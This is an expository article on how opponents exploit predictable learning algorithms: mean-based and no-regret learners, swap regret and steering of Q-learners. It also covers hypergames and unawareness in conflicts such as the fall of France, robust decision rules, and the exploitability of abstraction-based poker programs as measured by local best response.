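Deng and colleagues demonstrate this with a small game. In each cell below, the opponent's payoff comes before the learner's. (They use √γ where the table has 0.1.)

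| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the opponent loses 2 a round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, none of the learner's replies gives the opponent more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

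Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, and the learner always picks the action with the highest past total. These are the totals that each of the learner's actions would have earned:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left for about 550 rounds, during which the opponent earns nothing. Left's cumulative payoff then falls below Right's. Mid is now the best reply, but it has not yet recovered its losses from the first half, so the learner plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds. The opponent earns 2 in each of those rounds, for an average of 0.9 a round over the match. Deng and colleagues prove that this average approaches 1 in long matches, against any mean-based learner, when the 0.1 shrinks along with γ.

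The learner's regret in this match is zero, because it earned 0 in total and would have earned the same by playing Mid or Right throughout. Its policy regret is also zero, because the opponent fixed its moves in advance. This oblivious adversary gains only from knowing the kind of rule the learner follows.

Durmann and Kleber (2026) explain in *Mean-based algorithms* that low regret guarantees something about an algorithm's past performance, whereas being mean-based describes what it will do next, which is what an opponent needs to know. They draw on work by Braverman and colleagues to describe how a seller can use this predictability in repeated auctions. The seller starts with low prices, so that aggressive bids build up a good record, and then raises the prices. The bidder keeps bidding aggressively because the old profits still dominate its totals. According to Assos and colleagues, a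 seller facing EXP3 can capture nearly all the gains from trade in some auctions of this kind.

### Swap regret

The learner in the example never asks whether Right was a good choice in the particular rounds when it played Right. Swap regret does. With r_t(x) for the payoff of action x in round t, and X_t again for the learner's choice, it is

swap regret = max_π Σ [r_t(π(X_t)) − r_t(X_t)]

where π can be any rule of the form "whenever you played this action, play that one instead". Replacing Right by Mid would have earned the learner 1 more in each of the last 450 rounds, so its swap regret is 450.

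A learner whose swap regret per round vanishes limits the opponent's average payoff to the Stackelberg value V. We can show this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be nearly a best response to the opponent's mixture of moves, because otherwise the learner would have gained by swapping it for another. By the definition of V, the opponent can't average more than V against a best response. This holds for each group, so it holds for the whole match, up to a per-round error that vanishes.

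The example needs three actions because, with only two, low regret already implies low swap regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) defines an algorithm as manipulable if, in some game, a leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value by a margin that doesn't vanish. No-regret learners can be manipulable in this sense unless their swap regret also vanishes.

A learner needs more rounds to get this protection. Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. Their method runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, and the copies have to split the learner's experience. When the learner can see the payoffs of all k actions, the standard bound on regret grows by a factor of √k, so the learner needs about k times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. That is about three times as many in the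 game above, and a thousand times as many with a thousand actions. Even with this protection, the opponent still gets V.

### What the opponent has to know

The opponents so far know both players' payoffs and at least the type of learning rule. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) assumes an opponent that knows even more. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of each action's payoff and, after taking an action, moves that estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the payoff it received. The strategic player knows the game and the algorithm and sees every move, so it can keep an exact copy of the estimates. It then treats these estimates as the state of a system and plans its moves to control how that state changes.

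In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, replacing one of two Q-learners with a strategic player reduced the frequency of cooperation from 95% to 60%, because the strategic player defected while inducing the remaining Q-learner to keep cooperating. The strategic player's payoff was 0.205, compared with 0.104 for the Q-learner it replaced. In a random zero-sum game with four actions per player, the same replacement raised the payoff from 0.447 to 0.534.

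Steering a learner doesn't always hurt it. In simulations where a strategic player shared the interests of two Q-learners, the average payoff of all three rose from 0.159 to 0.240. The theory doesn't guarantee this gain, because at these settings the proven bound on the planner's approximation error is larger than any payoff the planner could earn.

An opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs may be unable to earn even V. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the opponent uses, the learner has a no-regret algorithm that hides which game it is playing and leaves the opponent short of V by a constant amount per round in one of the two games.

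An opponent can learn the learner's payoffs more easily if it knows something about the update rule. Zhang and colleagues consider a learner with two actions that always shifts its probabilities towards the better reply to the opponent's last move. The opponent tries a mixture, sees which way the learner shifts, and uses binary search to find the point where the learner's better reply changes. It then commits to a mixture slightly to the side of that point that favours the opponent. If the learner's regret is of order √T, the opponent's total shortfall from V is of order T^(3/4), which ignoring constants is about 0.03 a round over a million rounds. If the learner uses one of a common family of gradient methods with known settings, the opponent can estimate all the relevant payoffs, even with random noise. In this model each side sees the other's probabilities, but a real opponent would usually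 see only the actions. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the opponent receives advice about the learner's algorithm.

An opponent facing several learners can also get less than its Stackelberg value. In an example from *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022), two learners cycle through three pairs of moves, which give the opponent payoffs of 0, 0 and −1. The opponent averages −1/3, although its Stackelberg value is 0 even under the least favourable equilibrium between the learners. It has only one move in this game, so the example shows that learners can settle into a pattern that is bad for the opponent, not that they resisted being steered. D'Andrea proves that an opponent can still secure a lower benchmark, which allows for such patterns, if the learners meet a condition slightly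 weaker than no swap regret.

Even an adversary with full knowledge may have no efficient way to compute how best to exploit a learner. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves this for a broad class of mean-based learners, including Hedge with suitable step sizes. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of moves whose average payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible. The proof uses games in which earning a high payoff amounts to finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are connected, a problem known to be computationally hard.

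This result should give a learner little reassurance, because it concerns the best possible exploitation in specially built games that grow with the length of the match. In the three-action game, the opponent needed only to switch once, halfway through the match. The difficulty also disappears in zero-sum games. There, an opponent who can compute the learner's next probabilities plays a best response to them in each round, and its total falls short of the most that any plan could earn by at most the learner's regret.

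## Models of players who leave out part of the game

An agent that has listed every move in a two-player zero-sum game can keep any opponent from averaging more than the value of the game. If the agent has left out one of the opponent's moves, even an unskilled opponent may be able to exceed that value by playing it.

Suppose a defender can guard only one route into a building, and an attacker succeeds if he takes an unguarded route. The defender knows of two routes. If she favours one, the attacker takes the other, so her best rule is to guard each with probability 1/2, which holds his chance of success to 1/2. But she has never considered a third route, through the drains, so an attacker who takes it always succeeds. If she had known about the drains, she could have guarded each of the three routes with probability 1/3 and held his chance of success to 2/3.

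Her rule has an exploitability of zero in the two-route game and 1/3 in the real one. Randomising differently wouldn't help, because no mixture of her two routes guards the drains.

### Hypergames

Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 to model contests in which each side plays its own version of the game. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a version by its players, the moves each one has and how each ranks the outcomes. A player can be wrong about any of these. A hypergame is first-level if no player realises that the versions differ, and second-level if at least one does.

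If the attacker assumes that the defender knows about the drains too, he picks each route with probability 1/3 and succeeds 2/3 of the time. If he realises that she doesn't, he takes the drains and always succeeds.

He may only suspect it. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, describe a formula by Russell Vane for this situation:

HEU = EU − (EU − G)·g

EU is what a plan earns on average if the player has predicted the opponent correctly, G is what it earns if the opponent finds the right counter, and g is the chance of being outguessed. For the drains, EU is 1 and G is 0, so the plan is worth 1 − g. That beats the 2/3 he can get from mixing all three routes as long as he thinks the chance that she is guarding the drains is below 1/3.

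The closest published case to the hidden route is Bennett and Dando's 1979 study of the fall of France in 1940. Trencsenyi (2025) reconstructs their model in *Hypergame Rationalisability*. The French high command considered only two German attacks, on the Maginot Line or in the north, and in that game reinforcing the north was the rational choice. The German version of the game included a third attack, through the Ardennes. If France reinforced the north, this attack gave Germany its best outcome in the payoff table and France its worst. If both sides had considered all the options, the equilibrium would have been a German attack in the north with France ready to counter-attack in the Ardennes, a better result for France.

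The French case doesn't exactly match the hidden route, because the French knew about the Ardennes but discounted it for its difficult terrain. A planner who has dismissed a route can reconsider it at once when he hears of tanks there. Hypergame models often don't distinguish clearly between dismissing a move and being unaware of it. In the tabular form that Kovach and colleagues describe, a zero can mean either that the opponent doesn't know about a move or that he considers it worthless.

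Beliefs that make an outcome look rational are also easy to find once the outcome is known. Trencsenyi's program, which searches for them automatically, found 16 second-level hypergames that would explain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though he limited the players to four types of social attitude. It found only one explanation for the fall of France, in which the Germans knew that the French would go north, but he had already fixed the payoffs and the French version of the game. A hypergame that reproduces the outcome is therefore weak evidence that the players held the beliefs it assigns them.

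In the Falklands war of 1982, the sides misread each other's preferences more than they overlooked possible moves. Argentina seized the islands in April, and Britain sent a fleet and retook them by mid-June. Kovach and colleagues describe a hypergame analysis that models three moments in the conflict and attributes the outcome, which no side expected, to misperceptions. (They credit it to Rott, but it is apparently the one Hipel, Wang and Fraser published in 1988.) The analysis models each moment separately, so it doesn't explain how beliefs changed between them.

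*Game tree analysis of international crises* (1985) models the same conflict as a three-stage game in which misreading one preference can be enough to start a war. Suppose, as an invented example, that Argentina most prefers an unopposed occupation, followed by continued negotiation, war, and a humiliating withdrawal. Britain prefers negotiation to war, and war to accepting the occupation. If Argentina knows this, it expects an invasion to end in war, so it keeps negotiating. If it wrongly believes that Britain would rather accept the occupation than fight, it invades and Britain fights, although both would have preferred to negotiate.

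In 2001, Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen argued against explaining the war by misperception, because the long bargaining after the invasion did much to reduce the effect of any errors. But in the invented rankings, correcting the error after the invasion doesn't prevent the war, because Argentina's only alternative by then is to withdraw, which it ranks below war. If misperception mattered in the real conflict, it may have mattered mostly before the invasion.

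Repeated play also may not reveal that a player's model of the game is wrong. As *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) explains, a hypergame equilibrium can be stable if each player correctly perceives what the other does, even if they disagree about what game they are playing. Suppose a defender believes that nobody can cross a certain river, so she leaves the bank empty. The attacker knows how to cross but believes that she has guarded the bank. He stays away, and each year without an attack is consistent with both beliefs.

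The players can get out of such a position only if one of them explores by trying a move that looks like a mistake. Kovach and colleagues review work by Gharesifard and Cortés showing that if only one player explores, repeated play arrives at an outcome that is rational for that player. If both explore, play may cycle through the same outcomes.

### Discovering a move

Games with unawareness also model how players learn about moves missing from their view of the game. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, start with an ordinary game tree and record, at each point where a player moves, which courses of play that player is aware of. They then use several trees, one for the analyst and one for each game that some player might believe is the real one.

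A generalised Nash equilibrium gives each player a strategy for every game tree the player might believe in, and each strategy must be a best response within its tree. Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game with unaware players has such an equilibrium, by converting it into an ordinary game with matching equilibria. However, an unaware player in equilibrium can still be exploited. The defender who guards two routes at random while the attacker walks through the drains is in a generalised equilibrium, because her rule is the best one in the only tree she knows of.

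Using a move can make the other side aware of it. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of investors, who may teach a strategy to their rivals by using it. The attacker has the same problem with the drains. Suppose the first attack through them always succeeds, but the defender then learns of them and guards one of the three routes at random. Later attacks succeed 2/3 of the time. While the attacker saves the drains, his attacks succeed only 1/2 of the time. If all attacks are worth the same, he should use the drains immediately.

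But he may be waiting for a more valuable target. Suppose he expects to make ten ordinary attacks, each worth 1, and then one worth V. If he uses the drains at once, he can expect 1 + 9·(2/3) + (2/3)V = 7 + (2/3)V. If he saves them for the last attack, he can expect 5 + V, so he should save them when V is more than 6. During the ten ordinary attacks he succeeds about half the time, as the defender's model predicts, so she has no reason to doubt the model until he attacks the valuable target.

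Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper developed another framework for unawareness, which also uses a family of trees, some with fewer moves than others. A player at a point in the full tree may believe she is in one of the smaller ones. She expects to keep this view of the game, even if she is wrong and will find out at the next move.

Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, use this framework to study what randomising means for such a player. In an ordinary game, a player who remembers everything can get the same results by picking a complete plan at random before the start or by randomising at each move. An unaware player can't conceive of all the complete plans, so she can randomise only over partial plans, and over new moves once she discovers them. Foo and Schipper prove that any random choice of plan still has a move-by-move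 equivalent, provided that the player doesn't invent false events to explain how she got where she is.

Real defenders may well invent such events. If the vault is empty and both known routes look undisturbed, the defender may conclude that a guard took a bribe. She has noticed the surprise but explained it wrongly, so she leaves the drains open.

A player can also suspect that her list of possible moves is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual" move to her game tree, with her best guess at what would follow from it. They compare this to a chess program that searches to a certain depth and then estimates the value of the position. They suggest that a country may be more willing to make peace if it suspects its enemy has some unknown weapon.

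A virtual move can change what the defender should do. Suppose a guard posted at the vault, instead of on a route, would stop 40% of attacks, whichever way they came. In the two-route game, this is worse than guarding the routes at random, which stops 50%. But guarding those routes stops no attacks that come by an unlisted route. If u is the probability that the attacker has and uses such a route, guarding the routes stops 0.5·(1 − u) of attacks. The vault is therefore better whenever u is above 20%, even if the defender doesn't know what the unlisted route is.

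### Opponents outside the prior

Most economists would handle a defender's ignorance with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possibility before any evidence comes in. John Harsanyi showed in the 1960s how to analyse games this way when players don't know each other's payoffs. Halpern and Rêgo point out that these techniques assume the players are at least aware of all the possible moves. Sasaki and Kijima claim that any hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game, but Kovach and colleagues consider this claim much stronger than their method supports.

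An analyst can always assign a probability of zero to a possibility that a player has overlooked. But Bayes's rule multiplies each possibility's prior by how well that possibility predicted the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays there.

An opponent in matching pennies might alternate heads and tails. An agent who gives this pattern a prior probability of 1%, and otherwise expects a fair coin, considers the pattern more likely than not after seven rounds. After 20 rounds, the odds in favor of the pattern are more than 10,000 to 1. An agent who gives the pattern a prior probability of zero never detects it. The fictitious player also fails to detect it, because it behaves roughly like a Bayesian who is certain that the opponent is stationary. The longer the opponent alternates, the more confident such a Bayesian becomes that the opponent plays like a fair coin.

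In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, and choose best responses to their beliefs about each other's strategies. They proved that if each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using, the players' forecasts eventually become accurate and their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Kalai and Lehrer call this condition on the priors a grain of truth.

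The condition is harder to meet than it looks because the agent's prior has to include the opponent's whole strategy, which depends on the agent's own rule. The opponent who beat the fictitious player alternated only because he was copying the agent. If the agent had noticed the pattern and changed its rule, he would have changed his moves too.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this circularity is a general problem in repeated games. A simplified version of his argument uses matching pennies with deterministic rules. Suppose both players start with the same list of rules that the other might be using, and each can learn to predict any rule on the list. Suppose also that for every rule on the list, the list includes a rule that beats it in every round. If the agent's own rule were on the list, the list would also include a rule that always beats it. But the agent could learn to predict that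 rule and start winning, which is a contradiction. So the agent's rule isn't on the list, and the opponent, who is using the same list, has left out the rule he is facing.

Special priors can avoid the problem. If each player is certain that the other is tossing a fair coin, and both are, each player's prior has a grain of truth. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a much larger class of strategies, which contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. But some strategies in the class aren't computable, so a real program can only approximate them.

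### Worst-case rules

An agent that doesn't trust any single prior can use several. In the maxmin rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the agent has a set C of probability distributions and chooses the action a with the best worst case:

max_a min_{P in C} E_P[u(a)]

Here E_P[u(a)] is the average payoff from a if P is the true distribution. Suppose the defender believes that the attacker takes the first of two routes with a probability between 55% and 70%. Always guarding that route stops at least 55% of attacks, so she should always guard it. If her range is 40% to 70%, always guarding the first route might stop only 40% of attacks, so she should instead guard each route half the time, which stops 50% whatever the true probability is. If C contains every distribution over the two routes, the rule gives the minimax strategy.

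Robust Markov decision processes extend this to decisions that unfold over time. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent's action in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and leads to the next state s′ with known probabilities. In the robust version, which Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published in 2005, the agent knows only that the probabilities lie in some set 𝒫(s, a). It plans as if an opponent picked the worst ones at every step:

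V(s) = max_a min_{P in 𝒫(s, a)} [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′)·V(s′)]

Suppose a driver earns 10 for arriving by a fast road that is open 95% of the time, or 8 for arriving by a slow road that is always open. The fast road is better on average, 9.5 against 8. But if the driver knows only that the fast road is open between 75% and 98% of the time, its worst-case average is 7.5, so the robust choice is the slow road. An opponent who knows how the driver plans can wait on the slow road and block it. The driver's plan doesn't account for this because the model has no state in which the slow road is blocked.

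The set of cases is therefore a fixed assumption too. Every distribution in the defender's C gives the drains a probability of zero, so taking the worst case over C protects her no better than her original model did. She can enlarge the set, but if it includes an attacker who can defeat any defence, every action has the same worst case and the rule no longer helps her choose.

Worst-case rules are still useful because a set of possibilities can be wrong in fewer ways than a single forecast. A defender who plans for any probability between 40% and 70% is prepared whether the true figure is 45% or 65%. She can also describe the cases by their results instead of by the attacker's methods. "Someone reaches the vault" covers the drains, a tunnel and a stolen key, and it leads her to consider defences that don't depend on the route, such as a guard at the vault. She still makes assumptions, such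 as that the attacker wants to get into the vault, but these are more likely to be true than assumptions about the route.

How far to enlarge the set is a matter of judgement, because the maxmin rule takes C as given and the robust decision process takes 𝒫 as given. A defender can at least rebuild the model after any event outside the set, which an agent with a truly fixed assumption would not do, but by then the attacker has already succeeded once.

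### Formal games and open conflict

A formal game is fully specified before anyone moves. The standard definition, which Halpern and Rêgo use, specifies the players, the moves, every possible sequence of moves, whose turn it is after each sequence, the probabilities of any chance events, which positions each player can tell apart when choosing a move, and each player's payoff at the end. In an open conflict, at least one of these can change in a way nobody specified.

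The hidden-route game is still a formal game, even though the defender doesn't know all of it. The drains were there from the start, the attacker knew about them, and an analyst could draw the complete tree. Models of misperception and unawareness rely on such a tree existing. Trencsenyi allows players to hold beliefs only about moves that exist in the base game, and also assumes no hidden participants. Foo and Schipper note that the way their trees fit together implies an objective set of rules.

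| What happens in the conflict | What can represent it |
|---|---|
| One side misreads the other's preferences | Bayesian games and hypergames |
| One side discovers a move that the other had all along | Games with unawareness |
| A new party joins | A formal game, if the analyst listed that party in advance |
| One side invents a move that nobody had thought of | A virtual move, with a guess at its consequences |
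| Someone changes the rules during play, as the controllers of the Millennium Challenge war game did in 2002 | A formal game, if the analyst listed the change as a possible move |

This makes the models much better at explaining a conflict afterwards, when everyone knows which moves mattered, than at predicting one. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis note that Bennett's theory began as a tool for analysing past conflicts and wasn't designed for agents that have to act during one. They reviewed 44 studies that adapt it for such agents and found that practical systems often use simplified versions.

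Leonard Savage discussed a related limit in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a founding work of Bayesian decision theory. Taken literally, his theory requires a person to consider every possible state of the world and then choose one plan for an entire life, which he thought was absurd. People instead decide within a "small world", a simplified description that ignores most distinctions. Savage didn't believe that anyone could state complete rules for choosing a good small world, so he left the choice to judgement and experience.

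The states of a small world in Savage's sense are coarse, each standing for a group of detailed possibilities, but together they cover every possibility. By this standard, the defender's two-route model isn't a small world, because an attack through the drains doesn't belong to either of its states. She could repair it by adding a third state, "any other route".

Adding this state solves the coverage problem, but she still needs to know how her defences would perform in it. If nothing in the environment is working against her, an average over past cases may be good enough. Suppose nine out of ten earlier intruders who tried some other route came over the roof and set off an alarm. A careless thief might do the same, but an adaptive adversary looks for the route without an alarm. The 40% for the guard at the vault has the same weakness if the guard watches the door and the attacker can come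 up through the floor. Grouping cases is safe only if the adversary can't pick the worst case in the group. The same problem arises in poker programs that treat similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve.

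## Experiments on poker programs that simplify the game

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player zero-sum game, so it has an equilibrium strategy, but it is far too large for anyone to compute one exactly. Each player holds two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the other's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips. If nobody folds, the player with the better cards wins the pot. Before each hand, one player puts in a forced bet, the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. They swap these roles between hands, so the value of the game is zero.

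Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, report that the competition version of no-limit poker has more than 10^160 decision points. The variant with fixed bet sizes has about 10^14, and essentially solving it took over 900 years of processor time. Designers of no-limit programs therefore solved a smaller game, called an abstraction, and used its solution to play the real one.

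### Fewer cards and fewer bets

In card abstraction, the designers group hands of similar strength and similar chances of improving, and the program plays every hand in a group the same way. Action abstraction keeps only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot.

Suppose a cluster contains two equally likely hands, one that wins 20% of the time and one that wins 60%. The opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 100. The program must risk 100 chips to win 200, so calling is profitable if it wins more than a third of the time. The hands in the cluster win 40% of the time on average, so the program calls with both and loses an average of 40 chips whenever it holds the weaker one. The opponent can't choose the program's cards, but he can put money in the pot in the situations where clustering causes the program's largest errors.

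Finer abstractions usually make stronger players. But Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that even strictly refining an abstraction doesn't always reduce exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses to a best response in the full game.

### Bets that aren't on the list

A real opponent can bet any amount, so the program needs a translation rule that maps each real bet to a listed one. Schmid's example is a bet of 12,000 chips when the nearest listed sizes are 10,000 and 15,000. Hard translation picks the most similar listed bet, and soft translation interpolates between the two nearest.

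Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the program's simplified game includes bets of 100 and 400. The program uses hard translation with a cutoff at 200, so it treats smaller bets as 100 and larger ones as 400. If the opponent bets 180, the program must risk 180 to win 280, so it needs a 39% chance of winning. But it treats the bet as 100, for which 33% is enough, so it calls with a hand that wins 36% of the time. That call would gain 8 chips on average against a bet of 100, but it loses 14 against a bet of 180. If the opponent bets 240 instead, the program needs a 41% chance but applies the 44% threshold for a bet of 400. It then folds a hand that wins 43% of the time and gives up an average gain of 9 chips.

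An opponent who knows the cutoff can profit on both sides of it. Suppose that in the last round he holds either a certain winner or a certain loser. Against a bet of b into a pot of 100, the program should call with probability 100/(100 + b), because bluffs then break even. It has learned to call half of the bets of 100 and a fifth of the bets of 400. If he bets 180 with a winner, the program treats the bet as 100 and calls 50% of the time instead of 36%. If he bluffs with 240, it treats the bet as 400 and calls 20% of the time instead of 29%, so each bluff earns him an average of 32 chips.

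Soft translation can correct these frequencies. If the program treats a bet of 180 chips as 100 with probability 52%, and as 400 otherwise, it calls 36% of the time. Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed a rule based on this principle in 2013. However, if the program calls and betting continues, it plays as if the pot were 300 or 900 chips, when it is actually 460.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling wanted to measure how exploitable such programs are in the full game, where computing a best response isn't feasible. Their test, local best response (LBR), plays real hands against a program and can look up what the program would do with any cards. It works as follows:

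1. At the start of a hand, LBR gives equal probability to every pair of private cards the program could hold.
2. After each action by the program, LBR multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program takes that action with that pair, and rescales the results to sum to one. This is Bayes's rule, and it is exact because LBR has the program's strategy.
3. On its own turn, LBR calculates its chance w of winning if neither player bets again, by running through all the public cards still to come. Calling c chips to win a pot of P is worth wP − (1 − w)c.
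4. For each bet b that it considers, LBR calculates the chance f that the program folds at once, and its own chance w′ of beating the hands that stay in. The bet is worth fP + (1 − f)·[w′(P + b) − (1 − w′)(c + b)].
5. LBR takes the most valuable option, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

For example, suppose the pot is 100, there is nothing to call, and w is 30%, so checking (passing without a bet) is worth 30. If the program would fold to a bet of 100 60% of the time, and LBR would beat the remaining hands 20% of the time, betting is worth 60 − 16 = 44, so LBR bluffs.

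LBR's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling error. On average, LBR can't win more than a best response, but it can win much less because it looks only one action ahead. Lisý and Bowling showed this with a strategy that always calls. A best response waits for all the public cards, goes all in with the better hands, and wins about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR won only 34, because it went all in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%. When they made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 49.

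### What the test found

They then tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They also tested a research program, Full Cards, which distinguishes every hand but lists only pot-sized and all-in bets, in a game with half the usual chips. The figures are LBR's average winnings in big blinds per hand:

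| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4.04 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5.06 | 4.68 | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds a hand. Each of the four competition programs, which use card abstraction, lost more than 3 big blinds a hand in at least one setting.

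The results in the table suggest that card abstraction caused more of these losses than translation did, although Schmid attributes them to translation. The competition programs' abstractions almost always include pot-sized and all-in bets, so LBR's second set of options required little or no translation. With those options, LBR still won most of what it won with 56 bet sizes, and it won slightly more from Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling likewise concluded that card abstraction accounts for more of the exploitability.

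Even without card abstraction, a program can lose heavily because of how it translates unlisted bets. An exact best response limited to Full Cards' listed bets won only 0.09 big blinds a hand. With the 56 sizes, LBR won 2.40, and it still won 1.98 when the program used soft translation. Keeping all the cards adds to the risk because it leaves less room for bet sizes.

### Why the rankings hid the weakness

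In the 2016 competition, the winning margin in each match among the top three programs was less than 0.024 big blinds a hand. All three had similar designs. Each was designed to approximate an equilibrium, not to find the others' weaknesses, and none had access to another's strategy. A flaw they shared may therefore have had little effect on the ranking.

Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but did worse in the test, where LBR at its best setting won more from Slumbot than from Act1. The competition's winner, Baby Tartanian8, wasn't tested because its developers couldn't support the evaluation before the deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its random choices to save disk space.

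LBR's access to the strategy makes it a much better-informed opponent than a human player. According to Schmid, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against Claudico, another program based mainly on abstraction, and won a little over 0.09 big blinds a hand. LBR's best result against each of the four competition programs was more than 30 times as large. The comparison is rough because Claudico wasn't one of those programs, but it suggests that skilled people found only a small part of the weaknesses they could have exploited.

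### Solving again during play

The remedy, called re-solving, is to recompute the strategy for the bet the opponent actually made. If he bets 180 into a pot of 100, the program builds a new game that starts from that bet, solves it within seconds and plays the solution.

Re-solving can introduce another fixed assumption, because the program needs to estimate which cards the opponent holds, and that depends on how he has played. Schmid explains the danger with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the opponent has secretly made his choice, and the program solves for a reply assuming that he picked each option with probability 1/3. Every reply then earns zero on average, so the solver may return "always rock", which loses to an opponent who expects it and plays paper.

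Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, call re-solving safe if it guarantees a result no more exploitable than the strategy the program started with. The usual method lets the opponent, for each hand he might hold, either play on in the new game or leave with what that hand could have earned against the old strategy. A solution must ensure that, with any hand, he earns no more by playing on than by leaving, so he can't profit by changing his earlier play to reach this point.

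Schmid and colleagues compared safe and unsafe re-solving on about 2,000 last-round situations, starting from the strategy of a strong 2014 competition program. They measured how much each method reduced what a best-responding opponent could win with each possible hand. A method's score in each situation was the smallest of these reductions. Unsafe re-solving scored an average of −5.2 big blinds, so some hands became much more profitable for the opponent. Safe re-solving scored 0.09, and a version designed to maximise this score reached 1.0.

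DeepStack, which Schmid helped to build, re-solves throughout the hand. In the first two rounds it looks ahead only to the next round and uses a neural network to estimate what follows. LBR lost between 0.38 and 0.78 big blinds a hand to DeepStack in four settings where it had won between 0.5 and 4.0 from Slumbot. This is strong evidence that re-solving removed the weaknesses LBR had been exploiting, but it doesn't show that DeepStack is close to equilibrium, because LBR also lost to Full Cards until it tried unlisted bets.

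DeepStack also played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016 and won an average of 0.49 big blinds a hand. It beat all eleven who finished their 3,000 hands, ten of them by a statistically significant margin. But 3,000 hands gave each player little time to find a weakness. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus had a longer test in January 2017, when it beat four top professionals in 120,000 hands over 20 days.

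Both programs still simplify the game. DeepStack considers only a few sizes for its own bets and for the opponent's future ones, and its neural networks for the later rounds group hands into 1,000 clusters. Changing its list of bets made no clear difference to LBR's results, but the margins of error were about 0.2 big blinds. Libratus played the early rounds from a precomputed abstraction and re-solved only once the remaining game was small enough. Overnight, it also repaired the abstraction by computing responses to some of the missing bets that the professionals had been using to attack it.

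### How researchers measure exploitability now

In 2025 and 2026, how researchers measure exploitability still depends on the size of the game. In a small game, they can compute it exactly, as Li and Huang did in Leduc hold'em, where players can face only 288 distinguishable situations.

In larger games, researchers often train an opponent against a fixed copy of the program. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents won about 1 unit a round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round. The drop could mean that Solly improved, or that the training became worse at finding its mistakes. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm got some negative estimates of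 exploitability from trained opponents, although true exploitability can't be negative. For full no-limit hold'em, they describe local best response (LBR) as the common lower bound on exploitability.

Many evaluations still rely on matches. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested language models against their company's own program, which plays close to equilibrium. The best model lost 0.16 big blinds a hand over 5,000 hands. They explain that matches against such an opponent can reveal moves that lose chips against perfect play, but not moves made with the wrong frequency, just as a player who flips a fair coin in matching pennies wins nothing on average from one who always shows heads. They suspect that the language models are highly exploitable because they randomise so little, but the benchmark doesn't measure exploitability. *PokerSkill* (2026) also evaluates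 its language-model agents only against this program, partly because testing them against others would cost about 30 times as much.

Slumbot's results show that a match can greatly understate how exploitable a program is. The company's program won 0.19 big blinds per hand from Slumbot over 150,000 hands, while LBR had won about 20 times as much per hand from the 2016 version.

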